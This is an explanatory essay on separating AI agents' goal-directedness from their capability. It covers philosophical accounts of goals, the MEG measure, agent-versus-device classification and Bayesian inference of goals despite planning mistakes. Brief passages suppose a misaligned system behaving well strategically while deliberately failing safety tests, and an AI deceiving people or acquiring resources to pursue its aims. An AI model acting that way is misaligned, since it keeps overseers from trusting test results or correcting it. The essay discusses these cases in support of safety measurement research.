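# Measuring goal-directedness in AI agents separately from their capability

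## What goal-directedness is, and why success does not measure it

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and researchers have recently tried to measure it in AI agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions to carry out a task. The share of tasks an agent completes is a poor measure of goal-directedness because it doesn't distinguish an agent that lacks the ability to succeed from one that isn't trying.

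Two hypothetical mice each stand in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and each chooses a direction once. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic set-up with one mouse. Mouse A always sees the cheese and could walk to it every time, but heads for it only 80% of the time. Mouse B has poor eyesight and sees the cheese on the correct side only 80% of the time, but it always heads for where it thinks the cheese is.

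Both mice get the cheese in 80% of trials. Suppose B's eyesight is equally bad in both directions, and the cheese is on each side in 50 of 100 trials. Each mouse will go left about 40 times when the cheese is on the left and about 10 times when it is on the right. An observer who records only the cheese's position and the mouse's move could not tell the mice apart even after a million trials, although A leaves part of its ability unused and B uses all of its limited ability.

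Mouse C sees perfectly and always moves away from the cheese, so its success rate is zero. A blind mouse choosing at random would get the cheese half the time, so C must use its sight to fail every time. C has as much ability as A and more than B, yet it scores the lowest of the three. The proposed measures of goal-directedness disagree on how to rate the three mice.

We can't tell A from B by counting the cheese each mouse finds. We could put a lamp over the cheese, which should help B but not A. We could also test each mouse's eyesight separately or examine its brain. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods on artificial agents.

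### The vocabulary

A capability is what a system can do when it fully applies itself. A goal is, roughly, an outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards, though what else a goal involves is disputed, as discussed below. Goal-directedness is always relative to a particular goal. Mouse A is only partly directed at the cheese but may be wholly directed at something else, such as watching both ends of the corridor, and Mouse C may be wholly directed at avoiding cheese.

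*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in almost the same way, as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". MacDermott and colleagues instead call an agent goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues the goal. Their definition does not separately adjust for the agent's ability.

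Researchers state a goal precisely by writing a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much an agent pursuing that goal would value it. For the cheese goal, the function can assign +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. An optimal policy does as well as any policy can on the task, which here means going to the cheese every time.

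Mouse B's policy is the same 80% rule as A's when described in terms of where the cheese is. But B always goes where the cheese appears to be, so its policy has no randomness when described in terms of what B sees. No other rule would do better with B's eyesight. B is therefore optimal by the standard of what a short-sighted mouse can do, but not when compared with a mouse that sees perfectly.

Most of the experiments on artificial agents use a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a task as states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, usually with a reward attached to some of them. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple MDP in which the states are the cells of a square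 grid and the actions are up, down, left and right. An agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is. A standard algorithm can work out the optimal policy for a model this small, so a researcher can check each move against it.

A world model is information inside an agent about how its surroundings are arranged or how they respond to actions. In a neural network, this information must be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input, or in the fixed weights that produce them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations.

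### What it is to have a goal

Philosophers give two main answers, and the choice between them affects what would count as measuring a goal in the first place.

The first comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which starts from the problem of playing chess against a computer. A player can predict the computer's moves by asking which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. Predicting them from its physics is hopeless in practice, and the program of a good chess computer is already too complex to predict them from. Dennett calls asking what would be rational the intentional stance, and says everyone takes it towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese, without having studied any mice.

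Dennett's procedure in *True Believers* (1981) is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour this procedure predicts reliably and in quantity is a genuine believer with genuine desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

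This sounds too generous, and Dennett raises the worry himself with the example of a lectern. The stance adds no predictive power there. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A thermostat is a borderline case. An engineer can predict its behaviour without the stance, but the stance gives the rest of us a handy way to predict when the boiler will switch off.

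The second answer is that a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its behaviour. Donald Davidson gave the classic statement of this view in a 1963 paper, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, a person acts for a reason when they have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, they believe that their action is of that kind, and this attitude and belief together cause the action. The causal condition is needed because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, if a mouse would like some cheese to its left but walks left only because it always hugs the left-hand wall, its desire for the cheese did not cause its behaviour, even though the two fit.

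Later philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, argued that intentions play a role in planning that beliefs and desires together cannot, so accounts of this kind are called "belief-desire-intention" accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most defenders of the causal theory are also realists about mental states, meaning they hold that one may ascribe a desire only if the agent has the right internal state with the right content. This condition may be too strict for simple creatures. A mouse that seems to desire cheese might instead have a hunger drive that doesn't represent cheese at all.

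Mice A and B illustrate an important problem for measurement with Dennett's procedure. The beliefs we ascribe to an agent depend on the desires we ascribe to it, and vice versa. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, we first revise what we thought the agent knew or how much we thought it wanted something, and only later doubt its rationality. If a mouse walks away from the cheese, we conclude that it didn't see the cheese or didn't want it much, but the failed prediction alone doesn't favour either explanation. (In the formal version of this ambiguity, the same behaviour can be attributed to an agent's goals or to its planning mistakes.) Dennett doesn't have to treat A and B as the same, because the intentional stance applies to everything a system does, and putting a lamp over the cheese would distinguish them. But if two interpretations predicted all behaviour equally well, Dennett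 would say that there is no further fact about which is right, whereas a realist would say that there is and would want to examine the mouse's internal workings.

In AI research, the two answers correspond roughly to two kinds of method. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly base their measure on Dennett's idea. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) place methods that look for goals in a network's internals closer to the belief-desire-intention tradition. They are sceptical of both kinds of method. Behavioural measures need an exact statement of the goal, but it is hard to say whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or merely not to be hungry. Methods that look inside rely on the goal being represented there, but a mouse might reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure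 goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes the fit between a system and the researcher's chosen model of it.

The point about choosing a model seems right, but it does not fully support the conclusion, at least if one follows Dennett. He holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective fact. Likewise, a researcher who specifies the goal and the set of possible actions in advance can get a definite answer about that goal, though a different goal would need a separate measurement.

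The two camps' views also get closer as agents become more complicated. Dennett argues that a thermostat's "beliefs" could be about almost anything, because the same device would regulate the water in a tank if someone rewired it. If it were given eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its inner workings would make sense in fewer and fewer other situations. Predictive success across a wide range of circumstances therefore tightly limits what can be going on inside. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use both kinds of evidence, asking about internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

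### Two ways to misread a score

The first mistake is to take inability for indifference. Mouse B looks half-hearted but isn't. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. If it measures the blocks badly, it will pick the wrong ones, but it may still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with the measurements it can make. They complain that earlier work in AI often equated goal-directedness with performance, which they think reflects capability more.

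Conversely, a tendency can be mistaken for a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by age or gender. The bias makes its assignments worse than the system is capable of, so a test of productivity alone would underestimate its ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ask questions so easy that ability hardly matters. For example, a question might offer a system a red pot with $100 or a blue pot with $101 and ask it to take the one with more money. Even a slight preference for red will produce the wrong answer, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. Any current language model can tell which number is larger, so the pattern of errors over many such questions reveals the strength of the preference. In the usual statistical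 model of capabilities, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. Their model of tendencies instead makes success likely when the tendency lies between two limits and unlikely on either side, because too much caution can spoil a decision just as too little can. When they applied this to six families of language models, tendencies and capabilities together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone.

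The second mistake is to take competent behaviour as evidence that the agent has the goal one had in mind. If the cheese always lies under a warm lamp, a mouse that cares only for warmth will score 100% on a test of cheese-seeking. MacDermott and colleagues mention a more realistic case, in which one might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. It could be doing so while recommending things people like. Its success rate on the official task won't reveal this, because that task doesn't measure whether it is trying to influence preferences.

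Arghal and colleagues add a case that combines the two mistakes. A system whose goals differ from those of its developers might behave well because that serves its own goals, and it might deliberately fail a safety-relevant test for the same reason. Such a failure looks like B's from outside, but it is like C's because the system knows the right answer and avoids giving it.

### Why safety researchers want the two separated

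Suppose a model fails to carry out a harmful plan in testing. If it was trying but lacked the skill, a more skilful successor may well succeed, so the failure is reassuring only about the current model. If it had the skill but did not pursue the plan, greater skill is less of a worry in itself, and the main concern is whether new training or instructions will change what the model pursues.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls goal-directedness a crucial requirement for the most dangerous scenarios involving AI more intelligent than humans. It recommends more research into measuring goal-directedness in the most advanced models, in realistic environments. The paper suggests that this research could lead developers to include goal-directedness in their tests of potentially dangerous new models, though reliable tests would need much more work. Regulators have since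 taken an interest in what AI systems tend to do, as well as what they can do. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the European Union's AI Code of Practice is among the documents that suggest considering both.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a measure during training, either increasing it to get more autonomous agents or monitoring it for the risks that autonomy brings. They regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI using unethical or unsafe means, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources, to pursue a longer-term aim. A higher score is therefore not always better. They point out that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be only partial. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud.

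## A mouse seeking cheese: goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well Dennett's intentional stance predicts behavior. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a standard measure of randomness. A mouse's MEG for cheese is roughly how much better one can predict its moves by assuming it wants the cheese than by guessing.

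### From a goal to a score

The calculation starts with a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the corridor example, the variables are the cheese's location, the mouse's direction, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher marks the mouse's direction as the decision and getting the cheese as the target, and keeps the utility function of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

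Next, the researcher works out how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A mouse that sometimes goes the wrong way may still want the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues don't expect perfection. They consider every average utility that some policy could attain, from −1 for a mouse that never gets the cheese to +1 for a mouse that always does. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right. They instead use the policy of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, which does equally well and is more random. This way they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does, whereas the first policy would also assume that it does better on the left.

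This gives a family of model policies covering every level of success. The researcher finds the one that best predicts what the agent actually does, and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

MEG(π) = maxₘ E_π [ Σ_D ( ln m(D | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, m is a model policy from the family, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions D. m(D | o) is the probability m gives to the option the agent takes, given the agent's observation o, and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over the situations and choices that π produces. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

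Mouse A heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of Mouse A gives this move a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½, or −0.69. Mouse A's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, so its average log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69 nats.

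MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.69 nats, each trial doubles the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy. At 0.19 nats, each trial multiplies the odds by about 1.2 on average, and a hundred trials multiply them by more than 200 million. Mouse A's low score therefore means that knowing the goal helps only a little in predicting each move, even if the cheese clearly influences A.

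### Scale, bounds and influence

The numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary, since +10 and −10 describe the same preference for cheese as +1 and −1. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. The arbitrary scale was a problem for the older technique they adapted, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. With the mouse's utilities put directly into the older formula, the average log probability for a mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13, but it improves to −0.018 when the utilities double. MEG avoids this because its family of models already includes one for every level of success, and doubling the utilities only relabels the levels.

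The multiplier can also be negative, so Mouse C, which always runs away from the cheese, scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always goes toward it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely an agent's performance is to be accidental, and C's consistent failure is unlikely to be accidental. To distinguish the two cases, they suggest an optional minus sign in front of the score of any agent that does worse than chance.

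MEG is never below zero, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. The highest score is the sum of ln n over all the agent's decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. An agent reaches it if its policy is the only optimal one (or the only worst one). The maximum is 0.69 for a decision with two options and 1.39 for a decision with four, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

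An agent also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. Suppose the mouse's proposed goal is to make it rain. Every policy has the same average utility, so the most random policy with that utility is the uniform guess, and subtracting the uniform guess from itself leaves zero.

### Less able agents score lower

MacDermott and colleagues included every level of success so as not to assume that only optimal agents have goals. But a model of an unreliable mouse is itself an unreliable predictor, even when it is exactly right about how unreliable the mouse is. The formula gives these scores for the corridor:

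| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect success rate, but its goal-directedness score is just over a quarter of the maximum.

Mouse B has poor eyesight but always goes where the cheese appears to be. It also scores 0.19 if the model includes only the cheese's true position. If the researcher adds a variable for what each mouse sees, B's only optimal policy is to follow what it sees, so B scores 0.69 while A stays at 0.19. MEG can therefore distinguish the two mice only after someone has separately found out how well each one sees. Everitt and colleagues include such a check of ability in their own measure.

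Adding a variable for what the agent sees doesn't help with every kind of limitation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) adapts a classic puzzle about a driver with no memory. The motorway has a series of identical exits and the driver wants to turn off at the second, but cannot remember having passed any. Always turning or never turning is sure to fail, so the driver's best policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which succeeds one time in four. This driver makes full use of a very limited ability, but tossing a fair coin is the uniform policy, so the driver's MEG is zero.

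### CliffWorld

In tasks with many steps, an agent has to consider where each move leads. For an MDP, MacDermott and colleagues show that each model policy picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the value of the action, including the value of what follows if the agent keeps choosing in the same partly random way. The number β sets how consistently the policy favours valuable actions. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and when β is high, it nearly always takes the best action. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, β is ln 2.

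The policies in this family therefore differ only in β, which makes the search simple. The algorithm computes the policy for a starting β by working backwards from the last step, then compares that policy's average utility with the real agent's. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers β if the agent does worse. The best predictor is the policy whose average utility matches the agent's.

If researchers don't know the agent's goal, they can search over utility functions as well, for example by letting a small neural network assign a utility to every state and adjusting the network along with β. This search can miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

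MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent up an extra square. Its reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment replaced a growing share of the moves in good policies with random ones. With 10% random moves, MEG for the task's own reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at 50% and was close to zero from 60% onwards. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the scores fell from 26.1 to 0.09 as the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%.

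The score of 2.4 looks very low for an agent that makes nine good moves out of ten, given that an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the paper's other experiment. The kind of mistake probably explains this. MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but these agents were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A model that assigns a very low probability to stepping off the cliff scores very badly when the agent does so, so the best fit is a less confident model that also predicts the good moves poorly. If so, MEG depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

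The other experiment used only optimal policies but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four. The scores for the true goal were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, falling as the goal got easier except for a small rise at the end. Since every policy was optimal, the fall isn't due to differences in effort or skill. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit.

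When the algorithm chose the utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the official one. For the one-square goal, the algorithm averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 that the true reward gives, so it sometimes fails to find the best utility function.

### The choice of variables and situations

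A MEG score depends heavily on the variables in the model. If the target is the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. An agent may also get a misleadingly low score because the model leaves out the variable it cares about. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that an agent may be goal-directed even if those variables provide no evidence of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference.

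The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. The mouse that cares only for warmth gets 0.69 for cheese when the lamp always hangs over the cheese. If the experimenter places the lamp independently of the cheese, the same mouse will score zero for cheese and 0.69 for warmth. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such deliberate changes could separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them, but they leave this to later work.

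To use the measure, researchers also need to be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The computation may be infeasible in large environments, whereas CliffWorld has only 40 squares.

### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a system can be predictable without having a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal with a mechanical rule. It calls a system a "device" if it is best described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" if it is best described by a goal. Dennett's thermostat is borderline here too, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple. Describing a Go-playing network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal "win at Go" is very short.

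The method starts with equal odds on the agent and device hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule as the system moves. In the test, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and may make mistakes at any rate. Under the device hypothesis, it reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of this kind.

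Orseau and colleagues' method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. The odds were higher for this clumsier triangle because its balloon was hard to reach and its longer path provided more evidence. The method handles incompetence better than MEG does in this respect, but it estimates the probability that a system is an agent and doesn't measure how fully the system uses its abilities.

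The result depends on which kinds of agents and devices are allowed. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another looked like an agent if the agent hypothesis allowed changes of goal, and like a device otherwise. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description fitted it well.

Simon McGregor, a co-author of *Agents and Devices*, later helped to prove a result that challenges this approach. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo show that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. They prove this by supposing that the system believes it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it in fact does. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents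 by special features of their behaviour. They concede that such a belief would rarely help to explain anything, and that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are better than others.

The theorem means that a useful measure has to exclude contrived goals or give them less weight. MEG can exclude them by leaving the agent's own actions out of the target. In the most general version of their theory, Orseau and colleagues give less weight to goals that take longer to describe.

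*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, proposes another solution based on sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places. Such a function is simple to state, and an agent usually has to plan several steps ahead to do well on it. A policy could be chosen at random, or it could be near-optimal for a randomly chosen reward function, which may or may not be sparse. Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from a sparse reward function than from one of the other sources. They estimate the ratio of these probabilities by training a classifier to tell where a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability p to the more goal-directed source, the score is p/(1 − p).

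This removes the need to name a particular goal, but the experiments gave mixed results. In MDPs with ten states, the classifier could separate optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one place forever, which optimal policies did less often. But the same methods could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over every state. In a simulated taxi game, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, and their classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

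Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained on the models' activations ranked these groups correctly by how sparse their feedback was, even for copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse training leaves a detectable trace. That the trace is related to pursuing goals is a further assumption, and they acknowledge that they have no independent way to check it.

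### No cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard vary the mouse example to argue that behavioural measures go wrong. First they remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so even random wandering is optimal, and they object that any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This is a fair criticism of a loose definition that requires only optimal behaviour, but MEG gives every mouse in the empty grid a score of zero. They note in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true but not a problem for MEG, since a random mouse also scores zero when there is cheese.

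A mouse that searches the empty grid as hard as it can is a more troubling case, because it also scores zero even though it is plainly trying to find cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, in which the chosen setting provides no evidence. Putting some cheese in the grid would reveal the mouse's goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the theorem on causal influence covers this case depends on how one draws the model. If the model has an arrow from the mouse's direction to its fate, the theorem as stated doesn't apply. But its proof still works, because every policy has the same average utility and the most random one is again the uniform guess. The score is therefore zero with or without the arrow. It can rise above zero only if the researcher makes the route part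 of the target, but it then measures something different, namely whether the mouse prefers one route into the black hole over another.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later, and its goal may or may not include following the cheese into another grid. MEG can compare any two of these goals in a setting where they imply different behaviour, as with the lamp and the cheese. In CliffWorld, the search found a narrower goal that fitted better than the official one. But there are always more descriptions to try, and two goals that imply the same moves in every test will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no behavioural score can pick out the one correct description from an unlimited list.

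Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice in one grid, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If they compete, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best strategy depends on the other's, and the computation needed to work out both together grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness becomes infeasible to compute when agents influence each other.

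That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to measure one mouse at a time. A researcher can hold the second mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment, and compute the first mouse's MEG as before. The score then applies only when the first mouse faces that policy. If the second mouse learns and its policy changes, the researcher has to measure again.

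## A plan that fails: separating a goal from the planner's mistakes

An agent in a maze walks past a key, goes up to a locked door with a gem behind it, and gets no further. Its steps fit two explanations, that it wanted the gem and planned badly or that it only wanted to reach the door and planned well.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity affects all behaviour. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those numbers into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blind spots. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would get from one to the other. All of these pairs would produce the walk to the locked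 door:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Plans well but overlooks keys | Rewards getting the gem |
| Always picks the best action | Rewards exactly the moves the agent makes |
| Always picks the worst action | Penalises exactly the moves the agent makes |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | Zero for everything |

Collecting more data doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Putting a lamp over the cheese separates Mouse A from Mouse B only because we assume that a mouse that wants cheese will use better light to get it.

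The behaviour also stays the same if we reverse both the reward function and how the planner responds to it. Mouse C could be skilfully avoiding cheese, or it could want cheese and be perfectly wrong about how to get it. MEG gives it the same score either way, but anyone who wanted to help Mouse C would need to know which was true.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't single out the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any such program needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the agent's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three pairs in the table can be built by adding a line or two to a program for the behaviour, so they are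 all close to this minimum. Simplicity also barely separates the correct pair from its mirror image, which adds only a couple of minus signs.

They also argue that the correct pair for a human is much more complex than these artificial ones. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they call it a conjecture. A complicated pair could be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour, especially if a planner and a goal do in fact produce it. But even then, the correct pair would be shorter by only a few lines of code, which is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

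People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned all these assumptions from observation.

Another option is to look inside the agent. In one poker example, Alice has a very strong hand but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Reading her decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only to someone who knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

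### An agent that thinks a few steps ahead

An observer who sees only behaviour has to assume something about how the agent plans. The usual assumption, as in MEG's model policies, is that the agent knows the value of every action and picks better ones more often, with some random noise. Such an agent may pick a worse action by chance, but it never overlooks a key, because it has in effect already solved the whole maze.

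*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent searches for a route to its goal but can consider only a limited number of situations before it has to act. This budget varies at random and averages 38 in the main experiments. The search favours situations that look close to the goal by a rough measure, such as distance through the maze ignoring locked doors. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found, then searches again from wherever it ends up. A short search can easily take it to a locked door before it has considered that it needs a key.

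The observer reasons backwards from the moves to the goal by Bayes' rule. In simplified form:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(plans | goal) × P(moves | plans)

The sum runs over every series of partial plans the agent might have made, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal becomes more probable if an agent with that goal and a limited budget would often have made plans that lead to the observed moves, even if those plans fail to reach the goal.

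There are far too many possible plans to add up, so the algorithm keeps a limited number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. A guess gains weight if it matches the agent's next move and loses weight otherwise. The algorithm occasionally drops unlikely guesses and tries new ones. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, so it doesn't have to solve the maze for every goal in advance.

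### Doors, keys and gems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in mazes with three coloured gems, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys, and uses its only key on the first of the doors blocking the blue gem, after which it can no longer reach any gem. The planning model identified blue as the goal when the agent turned towards that door, two steps before it used the key. A noise model rated red most likely throughout, and its estimate stopped changing once every gem was out of reach. A third method, which assumes that agents can always still reach their goals, finished by rating all three gems equally likely.

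The noise model also did badly when the agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key. It treated the return trip as a series of random steps, so it was slow to revise its earlier estimate of the goal.

Eight people watched ten of these journeys and guessed the goal as each one went on. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with the noise model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was a small pilot study, and more than half the journeys contained the kind of mistake the planning model was designed to explain.

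In a larger test of accuracy, the planning model ranked the true gem first 74% of the time when agents were three quarters of the way through a journey. The noise model did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, mainly because the maze was too big for it to finish calculating the value of every action. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused its calculations on the situations that the agents would actually visit, it reached 80%. For ordinary journeys, then, the main benefit of the planning model is that it needs much less computation. The noise model had the same help in the examples with failed plans and still got them wrong, so those errors came from its assumptions about how agents make mistakes.

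*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. An agent can take an action it didn't plan, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In one of the tasks, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and spells "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in place. The noise model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

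The full model's guesses had a correlation of 0.87 with those of 18 people across 16 journeys in the maze task, and 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues also tested the model with one kind of mistake removed at a time. In the maze, a model without planning mistakes did much worse on journeys with bad plans, and a model without slips did much worse on journeys with slips. However, models with only random errors did slightly better than the full model on slips in the maze, and the noise model also did well on bad plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that those plans went wrong for only one or two moves, so they looked like slips.

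These correlations measure how well the model agrees with people, who may be wrong about the agent. They are good evidence that the model captures some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must have, but they don't show whether those assumptions are true of a particular machine.

### What the assumption buys, and what it costs

Assuming a planner of this kind removes the artificial explanations in the table. The observer considers only three goals, one for each gem, so the agent can't have a reward for making exactly the moves it makes. The planner always searches towards its goal, so it can't be perverse or indifferent. The observer only has to work out which gem the agent wants, and failed plans can count as evidence for that.

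The assumption does not fully separate ability from effort. A search budget of 38 situations could be the most an agent can manage or all it bothers with. The agent would make the same plans in either case, and the observer would draw the same conclusion about its goals. As with the mice's eyesight, someone would have to measure the agent's limit separately.

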